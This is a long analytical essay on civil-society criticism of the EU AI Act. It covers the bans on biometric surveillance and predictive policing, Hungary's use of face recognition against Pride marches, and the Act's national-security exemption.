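# "Packed with loopholes": the 2024 civil-society verdict on the EU AI Act

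## What did the analysis say, and which demands had been won or lost?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In April 2024, a few weeks after the European Parliament voted for it, three civil-society organisations published *Packed with loopholes*, by Day, Iwańska and colleagues, which assessed the final text. They concluded that the Act "fails to effectively protect the rule of law and civic space" and puts the interests of industry, security services and police first.

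The four authors came from three organisations: Karolina Iwańska from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Jonathan Day and Eva Simon from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), and Kerttu Willamo from the European Civic Forum. Liberties published the analysis as a report, and ECNL put the same text on its website on 3 April. Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* credited the analysis to ECNL alone. It also wrongly expanded "CSOs", the authors' abbreviation for civil society organisations, to "chief security officers", which makes its passage on who may file complaints for protesters confusing.

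The law was not yet in force. Parliament had approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explained at the time that lawyer-linguists still had to check the wording and the Council, where the national governments sit, still had to endorse it. The law entered into force on 1 August. The authors were therefore judging only the text, with no record of enforcement to check their predictions against.

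### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels. The top level is banned practices. The 2024 text lists eight, including social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. The second level is high-risk systems, which are either AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, or AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, assessing visa applicants and weighing evidence for the police. These systems are legal, but their makers must control risks, check data quality, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amendment has since moved the dates to December 2027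 and August 2028. The third level carries only disclosure duties, so that someone talking to a chatbot, for example, knows it is a machine. The Act has no rules for the remaining uses, such as spam filters and video games. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in this last level.

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a CV-screening tool, where the firm that builds it is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. A police force that buys face-recognition software is also a deployer. The legal name for that software is a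 remote biometric identification system, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. It can do so in real time or afterwards, from recordings.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council each settled on their own amended version. Negotiators from both then worked out a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The final trilogue took 37 hours, according to Agence Europe (2024), and ended with a deal in December 2023.

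### Why groups concerned with protest took up an AI law

Civic space means the conditions that let people associate, assemble, speak and take part in public life. The rule of law is the principle that law binds public power, backed by independent courts and effective remedies. In a September 2023 open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which Amnesty International published and also signed, the three organisations said the rule of law includes transparent law-making, legal certainty, a ban on arbitrary executive power, access to impartial courts and equality before the law. AI affects civic space and the rule of law when a public authority uses it without telling anyone. A person cannot contest a decision in court without knowing that software shaped it, and people may hesitate to join a demonstration if a camera can identify them.

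Day and colleagues open with three examples of what had already happened in the EU: surveillance of activists, software that assesses whether airline passengers pose a terrorism risk, and software that assigns judges to cases. The surveillance of activists threatens civic space most directly, but they give it only a phrase and a link.

The passenger example concerns a 2016 directive under which national police units screen booking records. Janneke Gerards describes the procedure in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A unit may compare the records with databases of wanted people and check them against criteria fixed in advance, such as a route known for drug trafficking combined with a last-minute ticket and payment in cash. Officials must then review any match by hand. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that, because the criteria must be fixed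 in advance, units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human intervention or review. Gerards finds the ruling ambiguous and doubts that human checks alone prevent discrimination. Still, the Court had used older law to restrict the most worrying version of this technology two years before the AI Act.

Since January 2018 a system at Poland's Ministry of Justice has distributed cases among judges in the ordinary courts, supposedly at random. The Moje Państwo Foundation (2021), a Polish civil-society group, cited media reports that the system had repeatedly picked the same judge in politically sensitive trials of one person. The foundation spent four years in litigation before a court ordered the ministry to disclose the algorithm. The system is still in dispute, and a 2025 case notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, concerns a judge whom it assigned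 "without knowledge of the source code". But a program that draws lots would probably not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Polish case is therefore good evidence that secret government software can damage trust in courts, but weaker evidence about what an AI law could have fixed.

### The five flaws

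The body of the analysis is a list of five flaws, which come down to this:

1. The bans have such wide exceptions, above all for police and migration authorities, that they may turn into "empty declarations".
2. A provider can decide that its own system poses no significant risk even though the system falls in a listed high-risk category, and the deployer's duties then lapse as well.
3. The fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must make before they first use a high-risk system, is weak. Deployers must list possible harms but have no clear duty to prevent them.
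4. AI that serves only national security falls outside the Act altogether, whether a state or a company runs it.
5. Civil society has no guaranteed part in applying the law. Its one formal channel is a seat on an advisory forum, and it can represent victims only where consumer rights are at stake.

"Packed with loopholes" credits the Act with holding developers to high technical standards, for instance in documentation and data quality. It also notes that practices which break data-protection or anti-discrimination law stay illegal even if the AI Act does not list them. But it criticises the Act for leaving too much for the Commission to settle later in guidelines and delegated acts (secondary rules that the Commission adopts itself). Its position on this discretion is a little mixed, since it also expresses hope that the Commission's new AI Office will use it to repair the impact assessments.

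### From the demands to the text

None of these complaints was new in April 2024. Earlier documents show what the groups had asked for at each stage. The first, dated 30 November 2021, is a statement by 114 organisations, which Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, drafted it with nine others, and ECNL and the European Civic Forum signed it. Its nine goals include impact assessments by deployers, public registration of each use, bans on face recognition in public places and on predictive policing, a right to redress, accessibility for people with disabilities, disclosure of energy use, and equal rules for systems that affect people outside the EU.

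A second statement, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which ECNL helped to draft, followed as the trilogues began. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) dates the appeal to July 2023 and counts 150 organisations behind it. The statement kept most of the 2021 demands and added two defensive ones, against a general exemption for national security and against the extra step that lets providers classify their own systems. The 2021 statement had mentioned neither the exemption nor the extra step, because neither was in the Commission's proposal. The coalition was now asking legislators to return to the proposal's way of sorting risks, which it had called "dysfunctional" in 2021.

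The open letter of September 2023, which Liberties, ECNL and the European Civic Forum drafted and coordinated, reduced the programme to three demands: that all high-risk systems undergo impact assessments with public findings, that legislators reject the security exemption, and that they reject the self-classification clause. The organisations won a weakened version of the first and lost the other two. All three points reappear among the five flaws listed in the analysis seven months later.

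The fullest scorecard is AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a separate document published the same day as the analysis. It carries AlgorithmWatch's name but is a coalition statement, with contributors from EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now, the European Disability Forum and others. It goes through the groups' demands one by one, including those on exports, accessibility and the environment, which the analysis leaves out. Iwańska contributed to both texts, and their passages on impact assessments and national security match almost word for word, so where the two agree they should count as one source. The table combines them. The labels in its last column are judgements, and "partly won" covers anything from a demand that was nearly met to a token concession.

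| Demand | What the 2024 text provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployer assesses the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and publishes the findings | A duty for public bodies, private operators of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance; police and migration authorities publish nothing | Partly won |
| Every deployer of a high-risk system registers its use in a public database | A duty for public authorities and those acting for them; police and migration entries go into a closed section | Partly won |
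| Accessibility requirements for all AI systems | Requirements for high-risk systems | Partly won |
| Full bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Partial bans | Partly won |
| Rights to complain, to receive an explanation and to have a representative | A chapter on remedies with complaints and explanations; representation only in consumer matters, according to Day and colleagues | Partly won |
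| Public figures on energy, resources and emissions for all AI | Providers of general-purpose models (models fit for many different tasks) must document energy use; reporting standards are to follow | Partly won |
| No exemption for the EU's large migration databases | The Act covers them, but not before 2030 | Partly won |
| A ban on face recognition in public places, live or from recordings, for everyone | A ban on live use by police, with exceptions; use on recordings stays legal | Lost |
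| Bans on risk-profiling of migrants and on forecasts used to stop migration | No ban specific to migration | Lost |
| Deployers must consult civil society and affected people in impact assessments | No such duty; negotiators removed it late in the talks | Lost |
| The same rules for AI that EU companies export | No such rule, even for systems that the EU bans at home | Lost |
| Security exceptions case by case only | A general exemption for systems that serve national security alone | Lost |
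| A fixed high-risk list, with no opt-out for providers | Providers may classify their own listed systems as not high-risk | Lost |

The groups did best on demands that resembled ordinary product regulation or public administration, such as those on paperwork, registers and accessibility. They mostly lost on demands to restrain the police, border authorities or intelligence services, and several of their partial wins do not cover those bodies.

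The result is poor compared with the 2021 list but better than having no AI law. ECNL itself has made the second comparison. In *Integrating civic space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU*, a later account of its work, ECNL presents the bans on live face recognition and automated predictive policing as results of its advocacy, while still warning of far-reaching exceptions. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament who had wanted a complete ban on live biometric surveillance, made a similar comparison in Computer Weekly, saying that without the Act "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable".

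### The complaint about process

Day and colleagues blame much of this on how the law was made. They say the process was opaque from the preparatory stage onwards, and that groups arguing from fundamental rights had little chance to contribute, least of all in the Council and the trilogues. They write that industry lobbyists, police representatives and security services, by contrast, "had great influence", and that negotiators rushed to finish the Act and left gaps in it.

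The secrecy is real, since trilogues are closed by design. Geese, who was closer to the talks, told Computer Weekly that the Council had watered down the list of bans "even after the final trilogue". The analysis offers less evidence of unequal influence. It gives no count of meetings and traces no amendment to a particular lobbyist, and the organisations' own success with impact assessments shows that they had some influence too.

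The timing is also less clear-cut than the analysis suggests. According to the analysis, the national-security exemption entered the Act in the last stages of the trilogues, and the self-classification loophole also arose in the trilogues. Yet the coalition was already protesting against both in July 2023, as the talks opened. The letter that the three organisations drafted that September attributed the exemption to the Council's proposed amendments and the loophole to amendments by both Council and Parliament. Behind closed doors, Parliament's negotiators gave way on the exemption, and both sides kept some form of the loophole. The lost duty to consult affected people fits the complaint better, because it disappeared only at the end.

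The analysis proposes a European civil dialogue agreement as a remedy. The EU treaties already require the institutions to hold an open, transparent and regular dialogue with representative associations and civil society, but no legislation sets out how, so each institution can decide whom to hear and when. An agreement would set common rules that apply before the drafting of a law begins. The analysis does not specify what those rules would be, or whether they would cover the trilogues, where the organisations felt most shut out.

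## Do the bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing restrain the police?

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act and have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on interpreting them that same week, but these are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Article 5 does restrain the police in one important way, by barring them from routinely using live face recognition in the street. Most of the other practices that worried Day and colleagues remain legal, often because the bans narrowly exclude them. Day and colleagues were right about that overall pattern, but wrong on one legal point and imprecise on several others.

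### Live face recognition

Police may use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

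Day and colleagues call these exceptions "vast" and argue that they undermine the purpose of the ban. The conditions are fairly strict on paper. A country must first pass its own law permitting such use, and it may allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. But these conditions don't remove the worry about protests. To find one face, the system has to scan every face that passes, and the list of crimes includes drug trafficking and membership of certain criminal organisations. With approval, police looking for someone suspected of such a crime could set up their cameras where a demonstration is taking place.

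Day and colleagues wrongly write that in urgent cases police could use these systems without a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 5 makes a completed assessment a condition of approval. In urgent cases, police may start before they have registered the system in the EU database. They may also start before the approval arrives, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Police would still need the finished assessment to get approval, though a force that starts without approval could arguably start without the assessment too.

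### Sorting people by their bodies

A separate ban covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as face or gait, to work out their race, sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, their religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union. According to Day and colleagues, the police have a "blanket exception". The drafting is muddled. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on its own, the second phrase does exempt the police entirely.

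But the recital explaining the ban (recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law) gives the much milder example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, and mentions law enforcement as one area where this might be useful. The Commission's guidelines also treat the exception as one for labelling and filtering datasets, including by police. On that reading, a detective may sort a lawful collection of photographs by hair colour but may not run software over a crowd to guess who is gay or who belongs to a union. Day and colleagues present the blanket reading as settled, but it is not, although the wording allows it and a government could well rely on it.

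Their example is also a poor one. They say the exception would cover the camera software that France introduced for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The French law of May 2023 allowed software to watch video feeds for a fixed set of events, such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a surge in the crowd or a person lying on the ground. It forbade face recognition and any processing of biometric data. Critics, including ECNL, replied that software cannot pick out suspicious behaviour without analysing people's bodies and movements, which makes the data biometric whatever the law calls it. They may be right, but the software would be legal even if the police had no exception, because the ban covers only a few kinds of sorting, such as by race, religion or politics, and software that spots a fall or an abandoned bag does none of them.

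### Face databases and emotion recognition

The ban on scraping has no exception for the police. It forbids using AI to create or expand a face-recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage, which is how the American company Clearview AI built its product. Day and colleagues list this ban without any specific complaint, but their summary leaves out the word "untargeted". Because of that word, a police officer who searches the web for pictures of one named suspect does not break the rule.

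The civil-society groups' objection is strongest on emotion recognition. The Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but police, border guards and courts may still use them. The Act's recitals justify the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in school, and raise serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That reasoning seems to apply equally to policing and border control. A suspect in an interview room or an asylum seeker at a border has less power than most employees and more to lose from a bad reading. The Act classes these uses as high-risk, but it exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime from the usual duty to tell people that software is reading their emotions.

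### Predictive policing

Article 5 bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime if it does so "based solely" on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The recital's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

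This exception applies only when the police already have facts linked to a crime. Day and colleagues distort it by leaving that condition out. Their summary says the ban applies "only when it is not supporting an assessment by a police officer", which suggests that a force could escape the ban by having an officer look at the score. Software may help detectives weigh the evidence if they already have a witness statement and phone records that connect a man to a burglary. If they have only a list of young men with debts, having a sergeant review the output does not make the system legal.

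The more serious gap comes from the word "solely". A developer who adds facts to the profile, such as past convictions or crime scene reports, can argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. The Act's own list of high-risk systems includes police tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, and these are legal if they meet the high-risk requirements. Forecasts about places also fall outside the ban, as Day and colleagues point out and the guidelines broadly confirm. A forecast that sends more patrols to a poor neighbourhood will still affect the people who live there, even though it names none of them.

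### Borders

The Act's general bans, such as the one on scraping, bind migration authorities like everyone else, so Day and colleagues' complaint that it "fails to prohibit any use of AI in the area of migration" is too strong if taken literally. But no ban is aimed at migration control, and the general ones often do not cover it. The rule on predictive policing concerns crimes, so it does not apply to software that scores an asylum seeker's credibility or a visa applicant's likelihood of overstaying. The rule on live face recognition concerns law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, and a recital excludes border-control areas from that category. Article 5 also does not cover forecasts of migration movements, which Day and colleagues fear states will use to help push people back.

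They also say that AI in the EU's migration databases will not have to comply before 2030. They name Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects; and ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers. The 2024 text sets an even later deadline, 31 December 2030, but only for components in service before 2 August 2027. The delay never applied to the bans in Article 5, which have bound these databases since February 2025, though they may restrict little at a border.

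### Why a few minutes matter

The face-recognition ban covers only real-time use, which is its most important limit for someone who goes on a march. If police film the crowd and run the footage through the same software the next day, Article 5 does not apply. The Act regulates this later use as high-risk. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they may request up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime. The Act also forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules belong to the postponed high-risk regime, so they do not apply before December 2027. Until then, the Act puts almost no limit on searching recorded footage of a protest, and data-protection law is the main constraint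 on police.

The ban's reach depends on what counts as "real-time". The Act defines it as capture, comparison and identification "without a significant delay", and includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". Police therefore cannot escape the ban by building a two-minute pause into the software. Under the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. The ban covers identifying a marcher while she is still in the square, but not identifying her that evening after she has left, even though she may receive the same fine.

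### Hungary

Hungary tested this line within weeks of the bans taking effect. On 18 March 2025, its parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate, according to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*. The first change banned assemblies that breach the Orbán government's "child protection" law, which prohibited depicting or promoting homosexuality to minors. In practice, this meant Pride marches. The second made taking part an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime. The third let police use face recognition for all infractions, when previously they could use it only for those punishable by jail. The changes took effect on 15 April.

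The penalties were designed to be hard to avoid. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for repealing the amendments, people could not convert the fine into community service, an appeal did not suspend payment, and the tax authority would collect the money after thirty days. Hungary's supreme court upheld police bans, including one on a march in Pécs that also commemorated victims of the Holocaust.

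EDRi's document, a legal analysis written with ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, describes how the identification works. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences keeps a register of biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces, made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. In an ordinary criminal case, the police send the institute a picture, and two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, the police use a faster route, connecting directly to the institute's system and submitting a still image. The software converts the image into a template, compares it with the register and returns codes for the five closest matches. The police then decide, without the two experts, which of the five might be the suspect and request that person's photograph from the government database.

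The four organisations argue that this counts as real-time identification. Police routinely film demonstrations and can open infraction proceedings on the spot, and a direct connection would let them get a marcher's name while the marcher is still there. The law does not require them to wait until the event ends. The organisations also cite the purpose of the ban. The recitals say that live identification can deter people from assembling, and the Hungarian law was plainly meant to do that. ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) called the case a test of how seriously the EU would enforce its own rules.

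The argument is reasonable, but the organisations inferred police practice from the legislation, as they acknowledge, and had filed a freedom-of-information request to confirm it. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people spotted face-recognition vans at both the Budapest and the Pécs marches in 2025, but these sightings do not show whether police identified anyone on the spot. The amendment in Magyar Közlöny, Hungary's official gazette, lets the authorities use any facial image that they hold or have recorded, whether it was taken a minute or a week ago. Article 5 bans the use of a real-time system, and a court might want proof of such use before it condemned a law that merely allows it. The guidelines' test also helps the organisations less than it seems to, because "at least" means that a delay could be significant even before the marcher has gone home.

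Fining marchers also may not count as "law enforcement", because the Act defines that term by reference to criminal offences and an infraction in Hungary is not formally a crime. The organisations answer that European courts consider the nature of the offence and the penalty rather than the national label, and that it would be absurd to protect suspected murderers better than jaywalkers. I see no good reply to the second argument. Their claim that Hungarian data-protection law treats infractions as crimes is weaker, because the definition they quote lists the two separately. Their best argument is probably that organising a banned assembly was a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. A camera used to find the organisers also records everyone else, and one year is far below the four that the Act's exception for suspects requires.

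Brando Benifei, the Italian member who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, sided early with the organisations. Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, reported his view that the plan would violate both the Act and data-protection rules. His opinion carries political weight but does not bind a court, and it too assumes live use. A Commission spokesperson was more careful, saying that legality would depend on whether Hungarian police used real-time or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. That is the correct legal question, but only the Hungarian police knew which type of software they would use.

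More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. Before the Pécs march that October, ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) called for infringement proceedings, in which the Commission takes a member state to court, and for interim measures to suspend the laws. A year after the amendments, ECNL wrote that the use of face recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged".

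Day and colleagues had warned that governments might use the Act's exceptions to legitimise face recognition through national law. But Hungary's law fits none of the exceptions, and the dispute was about whether the ban applied at all. The threat of identification did not keep people away from the 2025 Budapest march, which drew an estimated 200,000 to 400,000 people. ECNL calls it a record turnout.

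An election and a different branch of EU law changed the situation. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026. On 21 April the Court of Justice ruled in case C-769/22 that the child-protection law breached EU law, including the article of the EU Treaty that sets out the Union's founding values. The case dated from 2022, before the AI Act existed, and concerned the law behind the Pride ban, not the cameras. In June Magyar said his government would amend the assembly rules if civil-society groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). Nine days later the groups published their proposals.

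The Budapest march went ahead on 27 June without a ban or restrictions, although the law that had prohibited it the year before was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspected that this was because the government had changed, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). If he was right, the marchers' freedom depended on who was in office, and the law gave them little protection.

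On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law. The new wording, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), protects minors from material that can seriously impair their development, without singling out homosexuality. Since the assembly ban relied on the old provisions, it should have lost most of its force against Pride, whether or not parliament also repealed it.

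The power to use face recognition for every minor offence comes from other laws and never depended on the Pride ban. It was still in force on 18 June 2026, when the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners asked parliament to restore the narrower rules from before 2025 and then hold a public consultation on when face recognition is justified at all. It is not established whether the power survived the autumn. Hürriyet Daily News and Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, describe changes only to the child-protection law, but Robson adds that the vote was part of a wider package undoing Orbán's legislation, and another bill in that package could have changed the power. Without evidence of a repeal, Hungarian police probably still have it and can use it on footage of any demonstration where they suspect someone of an infraction.

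## How far does the national-security exemption reach?

The bans in Article 5 do not apply to an intelligence service that uses AI purely for national security. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers a private contractor working for the service. Another clause exempts systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for these purposes. For instance, an American firm could analyse images in the United States and send the results to a European intelligence service. The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to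 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What "exclusively" means

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who runs it. Under Recital 24 of the final text from the Council of the EU, the Act covers any use of an intelligence system for policing, even a temporary one. Under the same recital, a company that sells one product for both intelligence and police work must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence service that buys the product may still use it for national security outside the Act.

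The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that the Act covers all police work, including the prevention of threats to public security. It also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. But the guidelines confirm that the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency, or a private operator working for one, uses live face recognition to gather intelligence.

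Suppose an intelligence service buys face-recognition software from a company that sells it only for intelligence work. Neither the service nor the company has any duties under the Act. The service can run the software live on the cameras in a city square without the approval, impact assessment and registration that the police would need. If it later lends the software to police who are looking for an armed robber, the Act applies to the police, even if the loan is temporary. They must check that the system complies before they use it. To search live video, they must also meet the conditions in Article 5, while the intelligence service's own use remains exempt.

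The case is harder to decide if the intelligence service keeps the software. Suppose the police send it a photograph, and it runs the search and sends back a name. If it ran the search to help catch the robber, the purpose was law enforcement and the Act should apply. If it had already identified the man during its own surveillance and only passed on a tip, the exemption probably holds, because the recital covers other uses of the system but does not mention later uses of a result. An outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

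### The argument in the analysis

Day and colleagues correctly start from the fact that the exemption is automatic. A government does not have to apply for it, notify a regulator or show that it needs it. They get one detail wrong, describing the exempt systems as those "developed or used solely" for national security, which resembles the wording of an earlier draft. The final article does not mention development, so software built for spies loses its exemption once the police use it.

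The critics also argue that governments could invoke national security to introduce systems that the Act otherwise bans, such as mass biometric surveillance. The Commission's own example of live face recognition supports this, at least for intelligence work. The critics assume that governments decide for themselves what counts as a threat. They do at first, because the Act doesn't require anyone to approve the decision, but a court can disagree later.

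They then call oversight of national-security measures "limited, if not non-existent", though this varies by country. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the intelligence service to ensure accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They think these duties may match some of the Act's own. They also ask what happens in states with a record of questionable intelligence practices. The Act does not address this, because it leaves the safeguards entirely to national law.

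The last and most contested step of the argument is that EU law requires a case-by-case test rather than a general exemption.

### Is it a "rights-free zone"?

According to the analysis, the exemption makes national security "a largely digital rights-free zone", though its heading omits "largely". ECNL had already used the phrase when it presented a legal opinion by the international lawyer Douwe Korff. In *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, Korff (2022) examined plans to exclude military, national-security and cross-border police uses from European AI rules.

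Taken literally, the phrase is wrong. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU country and has no general exclusion for national security, and national constitutions still apply. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told the journalists' group Investigate Europe that he therefore expects the Act's exemptions to have little practical effect.

Article 2(7) of the Act also leaves EU data-protection law in place, but that law has its own national-security exclusion. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, reads the case law as limiting that exclusion to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence service's software uses data that a phone company or the police collected, both data-protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights apply. On this reading, a service escapes both only if it uses its own cameras, software and database of faces,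 and few such databases are likely to contain no outside data.

The exemption removes the checks made in advance. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Investigate Europe that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected often lack the means or the trust to complain. This is a better objection than the slogan. Someone whom an intelligence service has wrongly identified still has rights but may never learn of a reason to use them.

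### What the EU court has said

Recital 24 justifies the exemption by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to read this as exempting member states from EU law. Its main rulings on this point concern governments that made phone and internet companies keep or hand over customers' data.

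In *Privacy International* (October 2020), the Court held that a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, it said that national security covers preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social order. Ordinary unrest and serious crime fall under public security instead. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it held that a state may order companies to keep everyone's data only for a limited period, and only when concrete circumstances show a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

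Vogiatzoglou concludes that Article 2(3) arguably contradicts this case law, because it exempts private companies where the Court had exempted only governments. A future ruling could therefore make the Act consistent with the earlier rulings. Constantino and van der Linden argue more modestly that the Treaty did not require the EU to leave national security out of the Act.

The modest argument is sound, but it does not show that the EU had to include national security in the Act. In the data cases, the Court was interpreting privacy laws that already covered phone companies, and it stopped governments from exempting those companies. It did not rule that the EU must regulate every use of AI by an intelligence service, and legislators are normally free to limit what a new law covers. Even ECNL's own staff, Prabu and Wisniak (2026), list as an open question in *When National Security Becomes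 a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI. Day and colleagues were too confident when they wrote that the exemption "goes against the established jurisprudence".

The Court could do much of what they want without striking anything down, by applying its own definition of national security to Article 2(3). The Commission's guidelines already quote that definition and place road safety and the administration of justice outside it. A government that claimed the exemption would then have to show, if challenged in court, that its system really served national security. The definition's limits are unclear, though. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law describes public security in very similar terms, and that intelligence services and police increasingly work together.

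### Might it matter less in practice?

Vogiatzoglou also expects the exemption to be narrower in practice than it looks. Intelligence services often lack the money and skill to build AI without industry, and companies want to sell to the police as well. A supplier would have to make one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which may not be profitable. She suggests that the exemption may serve "more as a power play" than as a rule anyone uses.

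This is plausible for the Act's technical requirements. If a company documents and tests its product for police customers, the intelligence service probably gets the better product too. But this does little to limit live face recognition, because that ban covers only use, and a compliant product can still scan a crowd. Some companies also sell tools aimed at security agencies, such as Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

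Hungary's plan to identify people at Pride marches shows where the exemption's limits might lie. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament on behalf of Brando Benifei, said the plan would break the Act even if Hungary invoked national security or presented the march as a terrorist threat, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The report does not give her legal reasoning, but the case law supports her on the exemption. Fining people for attending a march does not protect the state from collapse, even if the government calls the march terrorism. Her conclusion that the plan would break the Act still depends on the police using face recognition live. A Commission spokesperson said data-protection rules would apply whether they used it live or afterwards.

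### How the exemption came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military AI. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added the words "or national security" in a compromise text later that year, two years before the final deal.

In March 2022, ECNL presented a counter-proposal, backed by seven other groups, in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022), a guest article for EDRi. The proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, would have kept any national-security exemption subject to EU law, with a test of strict necessity and proportionality each time. ECNL argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. It cited Pegasus, which police forces had allegedly used and abused even though it was nominally for national security. The final wording partly meets this point, because "where and in so far" ties the exemption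 to each use, but it contains nothing like the necessity test.

The best evidence of what happened in the Council comes from Investigate Europe, whose reporters obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes from 18 November 2022 in which France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The Council adopted its negotiating position less than three weeks later, on 6 December, according to European Sources Online. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting. An unnamed source in the European Parliament said the fight over the exemption was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

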